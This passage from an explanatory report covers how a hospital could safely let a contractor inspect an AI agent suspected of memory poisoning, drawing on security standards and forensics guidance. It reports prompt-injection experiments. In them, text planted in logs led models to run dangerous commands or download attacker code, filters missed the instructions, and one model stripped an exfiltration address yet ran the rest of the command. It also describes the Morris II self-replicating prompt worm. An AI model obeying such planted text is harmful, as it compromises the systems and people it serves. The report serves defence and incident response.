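Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from issuing dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the planted text in 72% of trials, but in 19% of trials it ran a dangerous command of its own. It ran none in 50 trials with harmless logs, which suggests the planted text influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands in 16% of trials with planted text and 18% without, so the planted text may have had little to do with most of them. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a suspicious command, removed the outside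 address that would have received stolen data, and issued the rest. The command would have changed a stored setting if the test software had not intercepted it.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes another experiment, in which crafted requests planted false monitoring data. The data led AI agents to compromise the groups of computers they managed. A filter that took account of the data's structure blocked these attacks without hurting the agents' normal work.

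None of these experiments tested a model examining another agent's memory for tampering. There is little reason to expect memories to be safer than logs, since a poisoned memory may already contain an instruction that worked on one model. METR's investigators had a milder problem, which was that the model reading their transcripts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

### What antivirus software can catch

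Antivirus software looks for known malicious programs and for suspicious behaviour by running programs. It might recognise a malicious pickle or a file that exploits a parsing flaw, though it could easily miss a new one. It would find nothing to recognise in a sentence about 14 Mill Lane. If the contractor reports that the agent's memory store is "free of viruses", the hospital still doesn't know whether the text in it could mislead a model.

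Filters for malicious text did badly in Shah's tests. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 planted instructions and Google's caught none. A freely available filter caught one and also flagged a harmless log. Amazon's did not inspect text returned to a model by tools, which included the logs. According to Shah, all the filters detected the same instructions without the surrounding log, so the ordinary timestamps and error messages seem to have disguised them.

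Malicious text can also bring in malicious code. Six of Shah's planted instructions tried to make the model run an attacker's code, in some cases by downloading it first. Six of the eight models attempted this at least once when they had permission to fix problems. A virus scan of such a log could find nothing, because antivirus software could not detect the harmful program until the model downloaded it to the contractor's laptop.

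### When an infection spreads

To spread beyond the contractor's laptop, malicious code has to write to something that another computer will read, or send itself over a network. If the contractor works on a copy of the evidence with the laptop disconnected, code from a malicious pickle file could spoil the report, but it could not reach the hospital until someone reconnected the laptop or carried a file back.

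Malicious text can spread only if a model copies it. In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this with Morris II, a worm named after one that spread across the early internet in 1988. They built email assistants that saved incoming messages and retrieved relevant ones when drafting replies. A malicious message contained text that led the model to repeat that text in its reply. The recipient's assistant saved the reply, retrieved it later and passed the text on. Depending on the version, the text also made the assistants leak personal data or send unwanted messages.

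Morris II ran in the researchers' own test system, with models that are now old. It also depended on assistants that send replies without a person reading them first. The MemoryDojo tests give more recent evidence for one part of the process, since poisoned memories often led an agent to write more of them. Those tests followed each agent separately, so they do not show how easily text would pass from a customer's agent to a contractor's.

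A contractor's AI assistant could provide that link if it kept notes between cases. It might read the hospital's logs, save a note that included the planted text, and retrieve the note at the next customer's office. Suppose it consults the note in $k$ later cases, and that in each one there is a probability $p$ that the text infects that customer's agent or another assistant, which then behaves in the same way. The average number of new infections from each existing one is

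$$R = kp$$

If $k$ is 10 and $p$ is 5%, then $R$ is 0.5 and the infection tends to die out after causing one further infection on average. If $k$ is 40, $R$ is 2 and the infection can keep growing. These numbers are invented, and the experiments above don't measure $p$ for inspection assistants. A contractor can control $k$ even without an estimate of $p$. Starting every case with an empty assistant memory reduces $k$ to zero for saved notes, but the planted text could still spread through a written report that another customer's AI model reads.

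## Rules and procedures for admitting an inspector

The hospital can decide what connects to its network and what leaves the building, even though it cannot see whether its contractor clears an AI assistant's memory between customers or where the diagnostic laptop was last week. Written rules on these decisions have existed for years, mostly for visiting computer repair technicians.

### Maintenance tools

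NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies have to apply. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for those agencies, applies parts of it to suppliers. A hospital outside the US government would follow it by choice or because a contract requires it.

Control MA-3 deals with outside tools for diagnosing or repairing a system. CSF Tools' *MA-3*, a copy of NIST's text, describes them as possible "vehicles for transporting malicious code, either intentionally or unintentionally, into a facility". The control covers hardware, software and firmware, whether a visitor carries it in, someone downloads it or it runs in the cloud. It therefore applies to a contractor's laptop and any AI model the contractor uses to read the logs.

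Organisations have to approve, control and monitor these tools, and review old approvals at intervals they choose. NIST lists six further requirements:

- inspect tools for unauthorised modifications;
- check media for malicious code before using them;
- stop equipment that holds the organisation's information from leaving;
- restrict tools to authorised people;
- monitor tools that run with increased privilege;
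- check that tools have the latest updates.

NIST's recommended sets of controls for moderate-impact and high-impact systems include only the first three. FedRAMP's *Maintenance (MA)* likewise doesn't assign the other three to any class of cloud service.

Checking media might well have caught the technician's infected USB drive at the power plant. Inspecting tools would have helped less against the Trivy attack, because the malicious release came from the usual publisher, and the rule about the latest updates would have encouraged people to install it. Monitoring privileged tools might have revealed a scanner collecting passwords, but such monitoring is optional.

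The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which publishes Canada's version of the catalogue, adds that an organisation should handle an infected or improperly modified tool as a security incident. If hospital staff find a virus on the contractor's laptop, they should check whether it connected to the network on an earlier visit, as well as sending the contractor away to clean it.

Under the rule on removal, if the contractor's laptop holds patients' names when the visit ends, the hospital has to wipe it, keep it or have a designated person authorise its removal. Few contractors would agree to have a laptop wiped or kept, so it is better never to put the evidence on it.

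### Remote sessions and visiting staff

Under control MA-4, which covers remote maintenance, the organisation must approve and monitor each activity, require strong authentication, keep records, and close the session and its network connections afterwards. For its most demanding class of service, FedRAMP also requires that either the remote computer is as well protected as the system it services, or staff disconnect the component being serviced, remove the organisation's information from it, and check it for malicious software before reconnecting it.

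Removing the information makes no sense when the contractor has come to read it. Control MA-5, on maintenance staff, has the same problem. It requires a qualified escort for visitors without the necessary authorisation, and staff must clear the system's working memory and disconnect its disks before the visitors start. That suits a technician replacing a power supply, but it would remove everything the hospital's contractor needs. NIST allows alternative controls where an organisation can't do this, and FedRAMP requires only the escort for its middle class. Giving the contractor a copy of the evidence on a separate machine would be a sensible alternative.

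For visits at short notice, the Canadian Centre suggests temporary credentials that work only once or for a very short time. The escort also has to understand the contractor's commands well enough to notice a dangerous one, and the hospital may have nobody suitable on duty that afternoon.

All these checks look for malicious code or unauthorised changes. None covers text that could mislead an AI model, so a contractor could pass them all and still bring an assistant whose saved notes contain another customer's planted instructions.

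### Guidance on collecting evidence

In *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, Brezinski and Killalea (2002) advise investigators to collect evidence before analysing it, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. Working memory and the list of running programs come first, followed by temporary files, the disk, and logs held elsewhere. They warn against shutting a machine down before collection is complete, partly because an intruder may have changed the shutdown routine to destroy evidence. Disconnecting the machine from the network can also destroy evidence, since some malicious programs erase it when they lose their connection.

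They also advise against trusting programs already on the suspect machine. Investigators should bring their own on read-only media, though even these may give false results if an intruder has altered the core of the operating system. Investigators should make a bit-level copy of the disk, then make a second copy from the first for analysis. Their notes should include the difference between the machine's clock and standard time. At the hospital, this difference could affect whether the email appears to have arrived before or after the change of address.

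NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* recommends ranking sources of evidence by likely value, how quickly they disappear and the effort of collecting them. It says collecting evidence on site is preferable to doing so over a network because the investigator has more control. It also warns that turning on extra logging after an incident can alter evidence and alert the intruder. If nobody knows yet whether the case will go to court, the guide recommends preserving the evidence by default as though it will.

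Both documents predate AI agents, but most of their advice still applies. The text the model is currently processing belongs with working memory, at the top of the list. The memory store is on disk, and the model provider's request logs are stored elsewhere.

### What European law requires of logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The article does not mention hashes, signatures or any other protection against alteration, so a text file that an administrator could edit would apparently satisfy its wording.

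Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use them. Neither article requires the logs to be tamper-evident. Six months may also be too short for an investigation. If an agent saved a false address in March and somebody noticed the misdirected letters in October, the log entry for the original email could already have been lawfully deleted.

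The words "under their control" matter too, because a hospital whose agent runs on an outside company's machines may have no logs to keep.

Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend a system when they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk as defined in the Act. They must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

These duties are not yet in force. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The hospital's agent may never count as high-risk. Annex III includes deciding who is eligible for public healthcare and which emergency patients come first, but booking appointments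 and posting letters probably don't count as either.

Even a log that meets the Act's wording may omit what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI systems share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The hospital's log shows that a supervisor approved the letter at 08:56, but not whether the supervisor looked at the address.

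### Proposals that go further

In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask organisations that deploy agents to set up tamper evidence and protect their logs. The guidance comes from an international group of researchers, companies and government institutes, and the consensus describes itself as "not a policy document".

The paper also states that regulators and standards bodies are converging on automatic, tamper-evident logs. The rules it quotes don't fully support this. Article 12 requires only that logs be automatic, and the quoted passage from a Chinese framework tells operators to maintain logs of system and user activity. The paper's examples of tamper evidence come from companies, including a proposal by IBM and a service that Alibaba Cloud already runs, so the convergence seems more advanced in companies' designs than in law.

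Sharif's Agent Audit Trail, the draft log format with the hash chain and tombstones, has even less standing. It is an individual submission that the IETF has not adopted, and the current version expires on 19 February 2027.

That version, from August 2026, adds a useful rule that software in a high-risk system must record the authorisation before the agent does anything that changes the outside world, such as sending a message. Suppose the hospital's machine crashes just after posting a letter. If the software logs letters only after they are posted, there is no record of this one. Under the rule, the examiner finds an approved letter with no recorded result and can ask the postal service about it.

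The draft is less reliable as a guide to the law. Sharif writes that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards, but it does not. The first version places the six-month rule in Article 12(1), but it is in Articles 19 and 26. The August version came out about three weeks after the postponement took effect, yet still gives August 2026 as the starting date. A vendor's claim to follow the draft is therefore not evidence that its product complies with the Act.

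It is unclear how many organisations follow any of these rules. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, states that mid-sized companies usually have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover their AI systems, though this is a practitioner's opinion rather than a survey finding. Regulators have no record of compliance with the EU's high-risk duties because nobody has to comply yet. For vendors, the closest thing to an audit is Dai and colleagues' study, in which every agent framework fell short. The hospital should ask its vendor to show how an outsider could check the log.

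### Collecting the evidence at the hospital

The hospital can combine this guidance with what is known about attacks on inspection tools to form an eight-step procedure. The procedure is not a published standard.

Staff first disable the tool that posts letters and make the memory store read-only, but leave the agent's program running. This stops further letters to Mill Lane and keeps routine merging and deletion from changing the store. Clerks have to book appointments by hand in the meantime.

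Switching the machine off would be quicker, but it would destroy anything held only in working memory. That could include the text the model was reading, log events not yet written to disk, and a malicious program that was never saved to disk. If the agent runs on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), staff can usually pause it and save its working memory to a file. On a physical machine they need a capture program, which overwrites a little of the memory it is copying. If they can do neither, and can't stop the letters any other way, they should switch the machine off and accept the loss.

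Next, staff copy the disk from outside the running agent. They can use the software that manages the virtual machine, or attach a physical disk to another computer through a write blocker, a device that allows reading but prevents writing. They should not ask the agent to export its own memory, because anyone who controls the agent can also alter what it exports. In the Hugging Face attack, agents put false command results into their own transcripts. Copying from outside takes skill, and the copy will include patient records and access keys. If another company hosts the agent, the hospital has to ask that company for a copy of the whole disk.

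Because the hospital's staff make the copy with the hospital's equipment, the contractor's laptop never has to connect to the network.

AgentDFIR, a free program for investigating AI agents, is one possible model for collecting the evidence. Its developers say that it can work from a copied disk and never starts a suspect program, even to check its version number. They also say that it ignores links an intruder could plant to pull unrelated private files into the evidence, and that it records every file it failed to copy, so that an unreadable memory file isn't mistaken for one that never existed. The project's page cites no independent test of these claims. One installation method on that page downloads a script and runs it immediately, so the hospital should choose the method that lets staff check the program's hash and signature first.

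Third, staff hash the copy and store the hash where the contractor can't reach it, such as in an email to the insurer. They then lock that copy away and make a second one for the contractor. If the contractor reports an altered entry, the hospital can look for it in the locked copy. Hashing a 500-gigabyte disk at 500 megabytes per second takes about 17 minutes. AgentDFIR's developers say that its check detects a single changed byte, but as with any hash chain, the hospital still needs a hash stored elsewhere.

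Staff then move the second copy to a machine with no network connection, using a write-once disc or a drive that never goes back to the hospital's network. The machine belongs to the hospital, and the contractor's programs go onto it only after the checks in MA-3. Malicious code then has no direct route from those programs to the hospital's network, or from the evidence to the laptop the contractor takes to the next customer. The hospital has to pay for a spare machine. Any AI model that reads the evidence has to run on that machine, so the model will probably be weaker than the best ones available online.

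### Reading it and returning the results

The contractor opens the copy without executing anything in it. They read memories as plain text, leave pickle files unopened, and run any complicated forensic program in a virtual machine that staff delete afterwards. An AI reader gets no tools and starts with an empty memory. These precautions guard against attacks hidden in the evidence, though planted text may still distort the AI reader's report.

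These restrictions also rule out some useful work. The contractor may be unable to search a vector database by meaning. A counterfactual replay requires running the agent, so it should come last, on another disposable machine with imitation tools. If the agent uses a model hosted by an outside company, that machine needs a connection to the company, and staff should block all others. The hospital has to decide whether finding the cause justifies this weaker isolation.

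Comparing the results of two independent tools guards against a faulty or compromised one. Suppose each misses 5% of altered entries. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same entry in

$$0.05\times0.05=0.25\%$$

of cases. But if four-fifths of each tool's misses come from a component they share, both will miss at least 4%, and the second tool has achieved very little. The Sleuth Kit's code is in many forensic products, so two different brand names don't guarantee independence. When the tools disagree, somebody has to read the original data, which takes time.

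The contractor should also compare sources. AgentDFIR sorts actions into those that a model only reported, those with a logged tool call, and those that independent evidence confirms. For example, a log entry is better evidence that an agent posted a letter than the agent's own note, and a matching delivery in the postal service's records is better still.

The contractor then returns the findings as a printed report, with no files, and the drives stay at the hospital. A printed report can't carry a malicious program, and printing removes invisible characters and working links. The report identifies each suspect memory by its number and hash, and staff look it up in the hospital's own copy, which is slow if there are hundreds of entries. Printing doesn't remove sentences that could mislead an AI model, so staff should not scan the report and have an AI assistant summarise it.

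Finally, the hospital installs the agent's software from the publisher on a clean machine, checks the version, and restores the memory from a backup made before the poisoning. It replaces all passwords and keys together while the old machine is offline. These steps remove hidden programs and stolen access that would remain if the hospital only deleted one false memory. Rebuilding this way can take days, and the agent may lose its most recent memories.

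### Four ways to handle the contractor's request

| Arrangement | What the contractor can examine | Main risk | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse access | Nothing | Tampering stays unfound | Staff who can repair the agent alone |
| Supervised access on site | The live system, including working memory | Infected equipment connects directly | A supervisor who understands the work |
| Remote access | Whatever the account can reach | An intruder uses the login or the open session | Strong authentication, recording, a checked disconnection |
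| Exported copy | Everything on the copy | Staff copy too little, or patient data leak | Copying skills and an isolated machine |

An exported copy suits the hospital best, because almost everything the contractor needs is on the disk. Supervised access makes sense if the machine is still running and nobody at the hospital knows how to capture its working memory. Even then, the contractor can keep their own laptop switched off and tell a member of staff what to type.

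Remote access avoids infected USB drives but opens a path into the network for as long as the session lasts. According to the Canadian Centre, unauthorised access during such a session could let someone insert malicious code, change settings or steal data. Remote access may be the only practical choice when another company hosts the agent. A temporary, read-only account would limit the damage.

The hospital has good reasons to refuse every inspector. It already knows the clinic's correct address, and it can stop the agent and restore Thursday's backup without help. Admitting an outsider brings a risk that nobody can quantify, and the inspection might find only that a stranger sent an email. Brezinski and Killalea call reinstalling a system the "easy option" and preserving evidence the difficult one.

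But the hospital needs an inspection to know whether Thursday's backup is clean. Without an inspection, letters to other clinics could keep going astray. If someone edited the database with a stolen password, that password will still work unless staff change it.

Giving the contractor a verified copy avoids most of the danger that might lead the hospital to refuse the inspection. If nobody at the hospital can make one, the hospital can refuse to connect the laptop that afternoon and find someone who can. Once staff have stopped the agent and locked its disk away, waiting another day means some extra work for the clerks but should destroy no further evidence on the disk. Logs held by other companies may expire during the wait, so the hospital should ask those companies to preserve them straight away.
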